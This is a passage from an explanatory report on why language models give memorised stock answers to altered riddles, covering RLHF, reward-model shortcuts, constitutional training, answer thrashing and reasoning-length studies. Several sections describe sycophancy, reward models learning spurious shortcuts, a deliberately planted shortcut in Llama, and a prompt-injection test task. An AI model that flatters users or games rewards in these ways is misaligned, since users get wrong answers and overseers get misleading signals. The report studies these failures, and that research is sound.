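RLHF can also favour memorised answers through the preferences of the people who compare responses. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters systematically prefer familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), this preference for text to which a base model assigns high probability remained even when the responses were equally correct. A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would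 therefore learn the bias too.

The formula for RLHF in the first section shows what this could do to an altered riddle. Let L be the starting log-odds of the stock answer, d the extra reward that the correct answer earns for being correct, and b the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Suppose raters also reward familiarity, by an amount a for each unit of log-probability. The stock answer then earns an extra aL, and the best attainable log-odds become

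L + (aL − d)/b = (1 + a/b)L − d/b.

In the toy cowboy example, L is 3, d is 2 and b is 1, which left the horse with a probability of 73% after RLHF. If a is 0.5, the final log-odds are +2.5 and the probability is 92%. RLHF would still have reduced the error from 95%, but the bias would have cancelled most of the benefit. For the correct answer to be more likely than the wrong one, d would have to exceed 4.5 instead of 3.

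If the correct answer were already ahead, L would be negative and the same bias would favour the correct answer. It's also unclear how strong the bias is compared with the reward for being right. Raters who prefer the more familiar of two equally correct responses might not choose a familiar wrong answer over an unfamiliar right one, or might do so mainly when they fail to notice the changed word.

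Preference training seems to reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research by Liu that traced the loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Instruction tuning had preserved the variety. After alignment training, 40% to 79% of questions in a test about common misconceptions got answers that all had the same meaning when the researchers asked repeatedly. Less variety could make overrides more or less common, depending on which answer was already more likely.

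Later training can also create new templates. The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used to train it after text prediction.

Reward models can learn shortcuts of their own. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, explain how this follows from the way reward models train. A reward model gives each response a score, r, and the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

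P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's actual choices more probable. If the preferred response is usually longer, the model can reduce its error by giving longer responses higher scores, even when the extra length is useless. Ye and colleagues also discuss agreeable tone, sycophancy, and words such as "food" that happen to accompany positive responses.

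They don't discuss memorised answers, but a reward model could learn to favour those in the same way. If its training data includes the original cowboy riddle many times and the altered one rarely or never, it can predict people's choices by rewarding any response that mentions the horse. RLHF would then train the language model to repeat the error.

Ye and colleagues reduced such shortcuts by penalising any correlation between the reward and features they specified, such as length. The penalty improved the reward models' accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. To use it against overrides, developers would first need a way to measure how closely a response resembles a stock answer.

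### A planted shortcut

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained the same shortcut into the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B to compare them. They fine-tuned both on restaurant reviews, chosen so that reviews mentioning "ambiance" were positive and the others negative. They then applied consistency training, which trains a model further on its own outputs to make its answers agree with each other, and tested how often each model still followed the shortcut on reviews where following it gave the wrong answer.

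Consistency training reduced use of the shortcut by 0.3 percentage points in the base model and increased it by 1.8 points in the Instruct model. Both changes are small. Across all the models tested, the training strengthened the shortcut about as often as it weakened it.

These figures measure how consistency training changed the shortcut, not how strong it was in each model beforehand, so they aren't evidence that RLHF makes shortcuts worse. Because Africa and Mani planted the shortcut after the Instruct model had finished its alignment training, the experiment also can't show whether alignment training removes shortcuts that a model learned earlier.

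Alignment training did make a large difference for sycophancy. The researchers first fine-tuned both models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. Consistency training then raised the base model's rate of accepting wrong answers by 19.8 points but hardly changed the Instruct model's rate. Training that protects a model against one fault may therefore not protect it against another.

### Where alignment training helps

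Some evidence suggests that alignment training should reduce overrides. Flan-PaLM learned meaningless labels better than PaLM, and the FeedME models sometimes broke a repeating pattern when most large base models couldn't. McKenzie and colleagues' contest also included a task called Prompt Injection, in which the model had to repeat a sentence without obeying a command inside it. Some of the worst results came from large FeedME and RLHF models, perhaps because they had become too ready to follow instructions, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring the prompt.

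RLHF can also make a popular wrong answer less likely. Larger base models more often repeated common misconceptions, and McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which RLHF reversed this trend. An altered riddle is probably a harder case, because the stock answer is correct for the original riddle, so a rater has to notice the change to mark it wrong.

Scoring by probability may also understate the benefit of tuning. Memo Trap compares the probabilities of two endings, so a base model can score well without being able to hold a conversation. A base model may respond to a question with a list of further questions instead of an answer. A tuned model will usually try to answer, and the user can ask it to check for changes or take the wording literally, though such requests often helped only a little in the experiments with altered puzzles.

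A direct test would give one model the original, altered and recast versions of the same riddles after text prediction, after instruction tuning and after RLHF. Researchers could compare the log-odds of the stock and correct answers at each stage, as in the car-wash experiment, and repeat the test in the dialogue format for the models trained on it. If alignment training helped, the log-odds of the stock answer would fall for the altered riddle but stay high for the original. If they fell equally for both, the model would only have become more reluctant to give stock answers.

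## Constitutional training and the record of Claude models

In constitutional training, a language model criticises and rates responses according to written principles, doing some of the work that people do in RLHF. Anthropic developed the method and uses a constitution to train its Claude models. The original principles are mostly about harm and ethics, and none is about checking whether a familiar question has changed. The error has persisted in Claude models, but none of the main studies of shortcut overrides isolates the effect of constitutional training, so the record does not show whether this training makes the error more or less common.

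### From critique to reinforcement learning

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful responses. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt and then criticises its own answer. In one example, it has recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and its critique points out that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
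2. The model revises the answer to remove the fault. It goes through critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tune a base model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful ones.
3. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both, along with one of 16 further principles, and chooses between them. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label for that pair.
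4. A preference model learns to predict these labels, together with 135,296 human judgements of which answer is more helpful. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

The last step works as in RLHF, except that a model supplies the judgements about harm. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than those trained with human labels, and the assistants almost never gave evasive answers. But with too much of this training, the assistants began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts, whether or not the phrases suited the question.

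Self-criticism would probably work less well on an altered riddle than on harmful advice. A reader can see the harm in the wifi answer from the answer alone, but has to compare "Friday is the horse" with the question to see that it is wrong. A model that missed the changed word when answering could easily miss it again when criticising its answer. Even for harmful answers, Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate, although the revisions usually helped. In large models, asking directly for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference.

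A model that rates answers could also pass on its own overrides. In the toy cowboy example, the altered riddle gives the horse log-odds of +3. If the rating model favours the horse by the same amount, it prefers that answer with 95% probability, and a preference model that matched this label would score the horse 3 units above the correct answer. With a penalty strength of 1, as in the earlier RLHF calculation, reinforcement learning could then raise the log-odds to +6 and the probability of the horse to 99.8%.

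The procedure would limit this effect, because the researchers restricted the rating model's labels to between 40% and 60%. They did this because step-by-step reasoning produced labels that were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. With the restriction, the largest possible difference in score is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.4, which would raise the probability of the horse answer only from 95% to 97%. The limit also applies when the rating model prefers the correct answer because of the word "Monday", so that preference could lower the horse answer's probability only from 95% to 93%.

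### What the principles reward

A few of the 32 principles include instructions to read carefully or pay close attention, but only to find harm. One is to read the assistant's last response carefully for help with crimes, and another is to pay close attention to whether a response encourages illegal or immoral activity. The principle that comes closest to rewarding close reading favours the "most helpful, honest, and harmless" response. A rating model could use it to choose the correct answer if it detected the changed word, but the principle does not direct it to look for changes.

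The AI ratings in this experiment also covered only prompts meant to provoke harm, while people judged helpfulness. People would have rated the answers to an ordinary riddle, so the principles could have affected those answers only indirectly.

Anthropic's constitutions have changed since then. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the company's 2023 constitution as a set of short, precise rules, drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one relies more on broad values and good judgement, and gives reasons for them. A document like this could encourage close reading of questions without a specific rule, because helping someone includes answering the question they asked.

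Any such encouragement may not cover shortcut overrides. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on tests of the two models, mentions passages in the constitution about the downsides of being unhelpful and about avoiding vague answers. A model that answers "Friday is the horse" gives a definite answer to the wrong question, so it is neither refusing to help nor being vague.

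Measuring the effect of constitutional training would require training two copies of one model on the same prompts and in the same way, except that only one is trained with the principles, and then testing both on original and altered questions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a recent procedure that shows why this is difficult, because it uses a constitution at three stages. The researchers first train a model on documents about the constitution. They then have a model answer questions with the constitution in view, and train on the suitable answers with the constitution removed. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges new answers against the constitution during reinforcement learning.

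The second and third stages also include mathematics and programming problems. If a model made fewer overrides after this procedure, practice on those problems could be the reason. A fair comparison would give the second copy the same problems but leave out the constitution.

### Misleading arithmetic

In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) tested reinforcement learning and a constitution separately on a related error. They gave models simple sums with added text arguing for a wrong answer, and easily found text that misled every model they tested, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude 2. This is nearly the reverse of a shortcut override, because the memorised answer to 2 + 2 is correct and the new material in the prompt is wrong.

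One model generated misleading arguments, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to penalise a version of PaLM 2 when it responded with wrong sums. When they repeated a false statement in the prompt, the original model accepted it immediately, but the retrained one resisted until there were thousands of copies. Training also reduced the effect of all but one of the kinds of misleading text that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of the training data.

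The protection was still inconsistent. Changing the last few characters of a prompt could make the same kind of text succeed or fail. Increasing the training set from 500 to 30,000 examples made little difference to accuracy on new misleading examples.

After about 1,000 training steps, the model also became much worse at copying short strings when the prompt gave only two examples. The drop was largest for equations, whether true or false. Its performance on arithmetic stories, some with irrelevant objects in every sentence, didn't change. The model had learned to resist misleading arguments about sums, but it showed no sign of getting better at picking out relevant details.

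The constitution, by contrast, was used only when the model answered. A larger PaLM 2 model received the question, the first model's answer and six rules, and could revise the answer once. This changed no weights, so it isn't constitutional training as Bai and colleagues carried it out. Revision made a small model that hadn't been trained against misleading text perform almost as well as one that had. It made the model with that training worse, and Freeman and colleagues couldn't explain why. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of having a larger model check the answer.

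Two of the six rules would be harmful with an altered riddle. One says to ignore confusing details, and another says "If a detail contradicts what you know, defer to what you know." The second rule helps when a user insists that 2 + 2 = 5. In the altered cowboy riddle, however, the detail that contradicts what the model knows is "Monday", and following the rule would lead the model to give the memorised answer about the horse. A constitution could therefore increase overrides if it told the model to defer to stored knowledge without distinguishing false claims about the world from conditions that the user is free to set.

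### An instruction about classic puzzles

Anthropic has also tried to prevent overrides with direct instructions in system prompts, the text that a developer places at the start of every conversation in its app. Two of the prompts in Anthropic's public collection, *System Prompts*, deal with altered puzzles. In the prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model to write out the constraints of any familiar puzzle and support each with a quotation from the user. Anthropic also acknowledged in the prompt that Claude could "accidentally overlook minor changes to well-known puzzles".

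The prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was stricter. When shown a "classic puzzle", the model had to quote every constraint or premise word for word before continuing, to make sure it wasn't dealing with a new variant.

This instruction could help as the STAR framework did with the car-wash question, by making the model write down the important detail before it answers. But a model can quote a condition and still fail to use it, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when it gave five crossings in the river puzzle. The instruction also applies only if the model recognises a classic puzzle, so it wouldn't help with the car-wash question.

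Anthropic gives no test results for these lines. Most research was also done without them, because the company's system prompts don't apply to its API, the interface researchers usually use to test models.

The prompts for the next generation, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, contain no instruction about puzzles. Anthropic dropped several similar instructions at the same time, including one about counting letters step by step. Plausibly, these were temporary repairs, and further training had since fixed the problems. Their removal does not prove this, however. Anthropic might also have removed the puzzle instruction because it did little good, or because users disliked having their puzzles quoted back to them.

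Test results suggest that training has not completely fixed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54.4% of the altered puzzles from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, and the later Claude Opus 4.6 solved only about a third of the altered riddles it answered without extended thinking. These scores don't rule out an improvement since Claude 3.7, because none of the tests compares the two generations on the same altered questions.

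Text attributed to the system prompt of OpenAI's GPT-5 contains a similar instruction to pay attention to the exact wording of riddles, but its authenticity is unconfirmed.

### Answer thrashing

Another kind of error shows that a model can give a memorised answer even after working out the right one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches repeatedly between two answers to a problem. Anthropic discusses it in a chapter on its models' possible welfare because the reasoning often reads as distressed.

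In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle, S. It reaches the equation −S/2 = −12 and correctly concludes that S = 24, but it keeps writing 48. It outputs "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrects the answer and then writes 48 again. The final response solves the equation to get 24 and, in the next line, gives the area as 48.

Anthropic often saw this when the answer key used in training was wrong. Here, the key gave 48, so reinforcement learning had favoured responses ending in 48. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it can reinforce a response in which the model correctly works out 24 and then writes 48. The model would learn to give the wrong answer to this problem while still being able to solve it.

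Evidence from inside the model supports this explanation. Anthropic traced the answer to a feature (a recognisable pattern of internal activity) that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. Another tool, which translates internal activity into words, described the model as recognising a classic geometry problem with the standard answer 48. Both analyses concern a single transcript, and such translations can be wrong, but the two analyses agree with each other and with the known error in the answer key.

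Answer thrashing differs from a shortcut override as defined here, because the model sees the same problem it trained on, not an altered version, and the memorised answer is wrong for that problem. It most resembles the behaviour of the small models that had memorised false sums but still computed the true ones internally. Answer thrashing and shortcut overrides may still share part of their process, since in both the wording of a question triggers a stored answer that the model's later reasoning doesn't remove. If so, a model could give the memorised answer to an altered riddle even after correctly counting the days from Friday to Monday.

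In the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts. Thrashing was about 70% less common than in the training of Opus 4.6, which would put the rate for Opus at around three in 10,000. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right answer. Occasionally it returned an empty answer instead, such as a list with no items.

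In that card, Anthropic also revised its explanation of thrashing, suggesting that memorised sequences of text in general can cause it, not only memorised answers. Thrashing had sometimes happened without a wrong answer key, for example when the model tried to write one variable name in a program and kept producing another. On this explanation, thrashing is somewhat more like the altered riddles, where the model also has to depart from a familiar sequence learned in training.

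Later cards measure related behaviour but don't give a new rate for thrashing itself.

| Model | Behaviour measured during training | Reported frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer thrashing | About three times the rate for Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Answer thrashing | Around 0.01% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Ten or more changes of answer | Above 10% early in later training |
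| Claude Opus 5 | Ten or more changes of answer | Never above 4% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. A model can change its answer many times for good reasons, so the figures don't mean that thrashing had become hundreds of times more common. In one example, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem after finding a defensible reading for each. This hesitation over an ambiguous question differs from thrashing, in which a model has settled on one answer but writes another.

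A transcript in which a model keeps contradicting itself is not enough to show that it has memorised an answer, because this behaviour can have other causes. While developing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested safeguards that changed the model's abilities as it ran, to stop people from using it to build competing AI systems. Early versions of these safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled answer thrashing.

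Anthropic saw no thrashing with this kind of distress in ordinary trial use of Opus 4.6, and expected it to be rare outside training. Overrides could still be common, because some are harder to spot than thrashing. A thrashing model describes the conflict in its output, but a model given the cowboy riddle can answer "Friday is the horse" with no sign that it considered anything else.

### How far alignment training carries over

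The principles used in constitutional training don't cover altered questions, so the training could affect overrides only by carrying over from other tasks. Anthropic's own research gives some reason to hope that it does. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the model's misbehaviour to almost zero on a test in which it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped.

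Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. As with the reading systems retrained in 2017, training on altered riddles alone might therefore do little for other changed questions. Explaining why details matter, or training on many kinds of question in which they do, might work better, but Kutasov and colleagues measured whether models behaved well and didn't test how accurately they read questions.

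A more recent assessment from Anthropic is less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, since some kinds of training can carry over even if most don't. But given Lindsey's assessment, it is risky to assume that a model trained to be honest and helpful will also notice one changed word in a riddle.

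Training might also carry over in a way that causes overrides. Anthropic compared the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 at several points in its later training and found that features linked to scepticism about supernatural claims had become more active on sycophancy tests, which often include unsupported claims from a user. Like the tuned models' rejection of short false claims, such scepticism could cause overrides if it extended to details like "Monday", but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

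### Comparing Claude with other companies' models

Claude is closely associated with constitutional training, but comparing its scores with those of other models does not isolate the method's effect. In the arithmetic experiments, Freeman and colleagues found Claude models the most resistant to misleading text. Constitutional training could be the reason, but so could the models' size, their training text or some other part of their training. Particular models also generated the attacks, and some attacks may have worked better against one company's models than another's.

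The training methods also overlap. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 with both human and AI feedback, and used its constitution at various stages in training Mythos Preview. The arithmetic experiments came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers describe their own training method as a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Comparing Claude with a rival therefore does not compare a model trained with AI feedback to one trained without it.

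Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than 50 percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on altered riddles but was nearly level with it on paired everyday questions. A general effect of constitutional training, good or bad, can't easily explain both results. Comparing Claude models with each other removes differences between companies, but not differences in size, data and training.

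## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and longer thinking

Unlike ordinary chatbots, reasoning models were trained with rewards for checkable answers, and they write extended thinking before they answer. Comparing the two kinds of model can't show which of these differences mattered. Researchers can test the effect of thinking in models that let the user switch it off or limit its length, since this leaves the weights unchanged. To study training separately, they can train copies of one model in different ways.

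Neither reinforcement learning for reasoning nor longer thinking has reliably removed shortcut overrides. In several 2025 experiments, longer thinking made models worse at altered questions, even when it made them better at the originals. Reinforcement learning helped a model follow a changed rule in one study, but may have brought out memorised answers in others. Reasoning models aren't necessarily worse overall, since o3's scores fell the least on the altered puzzles from Malek and colleagues.

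### Switching thinking off

Jang and colleagues tested models on 164 altered questions. For the mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote five variations on each of 220 competition problems. Another model and a human annotator rejected most of these, leaving 34 based on AIME, an American competition, and 50 based on the MATH dataset. The other 80 questions are puzzles that a small change has made trivial. In one, a gardener must measure exactly 3 gallons of water and has a 3-gallon jug.

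Four of the models can answer with thinking on or off. The table shows how turning it on changed their accuracy, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4% → 29.6% | 47.1% → 30.6% | 67.7% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7% → 20.8% | 53.5% → 23.3% | 64.5% → 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2% → 46.1% | 49.8% → 48.0% | 65.9% → 65.6% |
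| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7% → 46.7% | 36.0% → 32.0% | 73.3% → 52.8% |

Accuracy fell in all twelve comparisons. The drops for Gemini, and for Claude on mathematics, are small enough to be due to chance, but the Qwen3 models lost between 14 and 30 points. The prompt always asked the models to reason step by step, so they still wrote out some working with thinking off. The comparison is therefore between short and long reasoning, not between reasoning and an immediate answer.

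Jang and colleagues also cut off Qwen3-32B's thinking after a set number of tokens and made it answer.

| Limit on thinking | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No added limit | 29.6% | 72.8% |

More thinking raised accuracy on the original problems but lowered it on the altered ones. The results for MATH had the same pattern. Many of the altered problems are easier, which may explain why 2,000 tokens were enough for them, but not why accuracy fell as the limit rose. A short limit isn't a practical remedy, because a user would have to know in advance which questions had been altered.

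To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers compared each paragraph of a solution with the standard solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original problem's solution, then dropped sharply. They describe three patterns in the reasoning: repeatedly reinterpreting a plain condition, suspecting a typing error, and attending to only part of the instructions.

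Some of the fall on mathematics may come from faulty questions. The paper prints six of the altered problems with their answers, and three of those answers are wrong:

- One problem asks which values of x make (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equal 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction. The key gives 1/36, but 1/84 is possible.
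- The last asks for the smallest value of a sum in which one number can be anything above 1. There is no smallest value, because that number can always be closer to 1.

A model that works longer is more likely to notice such problems and then be marked wrong. This can't easily explain why the Qwen3 models also did far worse on the puzzles, whose answers are much simpler.

Reminders in the prompt helped more here than in most of the earlier puzzle experiments. Qwen3-32B was tested with three reminders that the question had no errors and that the model must follow it. The best of them raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on altered MATH problems, without lowering it on the originals. On the altered AIME problems, this reminder worked about as well as switching thinking off.

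More thinking did not hurt every model. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 26.5% on the altered MATH problems at low effort and 38.5% at high effort, and it also improved slightly on the AIME problems.

### Trivial questions that look like paradoxes

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer thinking makes models less accurate. One of their test sets has 812 trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes.

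The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday. The chance that all 23 birthdays differ is

365/365 × 364/365 × ... × 343/365 ≈ 0.493,

so the chance of a shared birthday is 50.7%. The altered question describes a room of n people in which the chance of a shared birthday is 50.7%, but then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, because the question mentions one room. The familiar calculation gives 23, which is the number of people.

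Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on these questions as they thought for longer. They typically began by comparing the problem to the birthday paradox or another famous problem, then applied the famous problem's complicated solution. By contrast, o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable when it chose its own thinking length, and Qwen3-32B became more accurate with longer thinking.

Most of the questions also contained one to seven distractors, which were unrelated mathematical statements. In a separate set of plain counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, distractors generally lowered accuracy. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 70% of its shortest responses and 30% of its longest. In the paradox questions, however, distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3.

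Gema and colleagues attribute this reversal to how easily o3 can recognise the paradox. Without distractors, the wording strongly suggests a famous paradox, so o3 attempts the famous solution. Adding several unrelated statements makes the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 is more likely to answer the simple question. This explanation fits the scores well, but the researchers couldn't check it against o3's reasoning, which OpenAI hides. The unrelated mathematics might instead make it more obvious that the question is a trick.

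The plain counting questions serve roughly as recast versions. Models answered them almost perfectly with little or no thinking, so they could evidently count. But the paradox scores count all wrong answers alike, so they don't show how often a model gave the memorised one, such as 23.

Extra thinking can lead a model away from a correct answer, as happened with one of the plain questions. The prompt mentions a board game and a video game, gives a 13% chance that they are imported, and asks how many games there are. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without extended thinking. With a large thinking budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, and finally answered 26, which is 13 × 2. This was distraction rather than an override, because the model wasn't following a familiar question.

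Gema and colleagues varied the length of thinking in two ways. First, they set a budget and told the model that it "MUST USE ALL" of it, which might itself push a model to look for complications. Second, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses to each question, and compared the shorter responses with the longer ones. With this second method, confusion may cause a long response rather than result from it. Accuracy on the paradox questions fell with length under both methods for Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which is fairly convincing because the methods have different weaknesses.

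### Older tests of the pull towards familiar text

Longer thinking did little harm on older tests. Gema and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, including Memo Trap, the test with new endings for famous sayings. Most scores stayed flat or improved as thinking increased. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved. Sonnet 4 did worse with thinking on than with it off, but longer thinking didn't lower its score further.

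In another task, Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as π = 462. Sonnet 4 improved with more thinking, and the two OpenAI models changed little. Longer thinking also did not clearly hurt any of the three models on four sets of school arithmetic problems, even though one set included irrelevant details. The paradox questions therefore show that longer thinking can make a model more likely to answer a familiar question instead of the one asked, but not that it usually does, because the researchers designed those questions to find such failures.

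Thinking can also make a model much more accurate without removing its preference for likely answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their GPT-4 experiments on o1-preview, an early version of o1. On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. GPT-4 had scored 13% and 51%, so accuracy rose greatly for both kinds of message, but the gap between them remained.

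o1-preview did much better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, which are a little like altered questions. Asked to form an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first, it was right 99.9% of the time. It still used far more thinking tokens for this than for ordinary acronyms. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by starting every word with the same letter, o1-preview also did clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It is a 2024 model, so these results are now mostly of historical interest, but they suggest that high accuracy can hide a remaining preference for the familiar task.

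### Training on one rule and testing on another

The experiments so far changed how long a model thinks. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of training by training one model further in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate given solutions, as in instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct attempts.

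One task is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states this rule. With a queen, two 4s and a 2, a correct answer under the training rule is 10 + 4 × 4 − 2. Under the test rule the same expression equals 26, and a correct answer is 12 + 4 + 4 × 2.

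In the other task, the model follows directions through a city. It trained with compass directions, such as "north", and was tested with "left" and "right". The table shows success under the changed rules, measured per game for the cards and per step for navigation. Both kinds of training started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
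|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown in a picture | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Supervised training made the model worse in all four cases, and the model lost almost all its ability to navigate with the new directions. This resembles the Knights and Knaves experiment, in which fine-tuned models failed when the puzzle swapped the meanings of the two roles. Reinforcement learning improved the results each time, though only by three or four points in the card game.

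Part of this improvement depended on feedback during an attempt, which showed the model whether its answer was right and let it revise. With up to ten checks, reinforcement learning improved results in the text card game under the new rule by 6.0 points, but with one check the gain was 0.5. Someone who asks an altered riddle usually gives no feedback, so the gain there might be closer to 0.5 points.

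Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning failed when they started from a model already trained too heavily on the old rule. The model kept applying that rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't restore its performance on the new one. This may be the most relevant result for famous riddles, because a model has seen their usual answers many times before reasoning training begins.

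The difference between supervised training and reinforcement learning may also depend on the training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the examples to make supervised training generalise better. It also cites research in which small models reasoned better after supervised training on another model's outputs than after reinforcement learning.

Jang and colleagues found less encouraging results for reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5. They suggest that reinforcement learning may make models more rigid, but this depends on how accuracy is measured. When all solutions were counted, the reasoning model DeepScaleR solved 33.8% of the altered AIME problems, and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 24.6%. When the only solutions counted were those in which the model had understood the altered condition, DeepScaleR scored 38.3% and the ordinary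 model 39.9%.

The difference arises because DeepScaleR noticed the condition 82% of the time and the ordinary model only 57%. On these figures, reasoning training helped a small model notice the change but didn't help it act on what it noticed. Among larger models, some reasoning versions did better than the ordinary model and others did worse. These comparisons also don't separate the effects of training from those of longer thinking.

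### Better scores from random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve scores even when the rewards don't depend on whether the answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

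A possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during its training on text, and reinforcement learning helped it retrieve the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether the model had seen the problems by showing it only the first part of each one. One problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", a general Qwen2.5 model completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7.

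| Given the first 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the wording exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| Newer problems: completes the wording exactly | 0% | 0% |
| Newer problems: gives the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The newer problems come from a version of LiveMathBench released in 2025, after Qwen2.5. Qwen did well on MATH-500 but failed on these, which is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the older problems.

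Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made it worse quickly. They conclude that the earlier gains came from memorised answers, not from Qwen's general mathematical ability. But the new problems were long calculations with decimals, and the rewards gave partial credit for close answers, so memorisation wasn't the only difference between the two experiments.

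They also describe how random rewards could strengthen a memorised answer. The training algorithm discourages large changes in each token's probability, with limits set here at 20% above and below its old value. The effects of random rewards average out within these limits, but outside them the algorithm tends to push the probability back. A token that starts at 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, so the algorithm can push it back from either side. A token that starts at 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. Its probability can never reach the upper limit, so only the upward push from below 68% remains. Random rewards would therefore tend to reinforce outputs that the model already gives a high probability.

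*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved. One rival explanation is that training made the model use a code-like style of reasoning it already had. Another study found the effect of the limits too small to matter, and found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also suggests that random rewards can make existing abilities easier to use. It trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no test problems for training to help the models recall, and the results depended sharply on whether the strings came with instructions to solve a maths problem.

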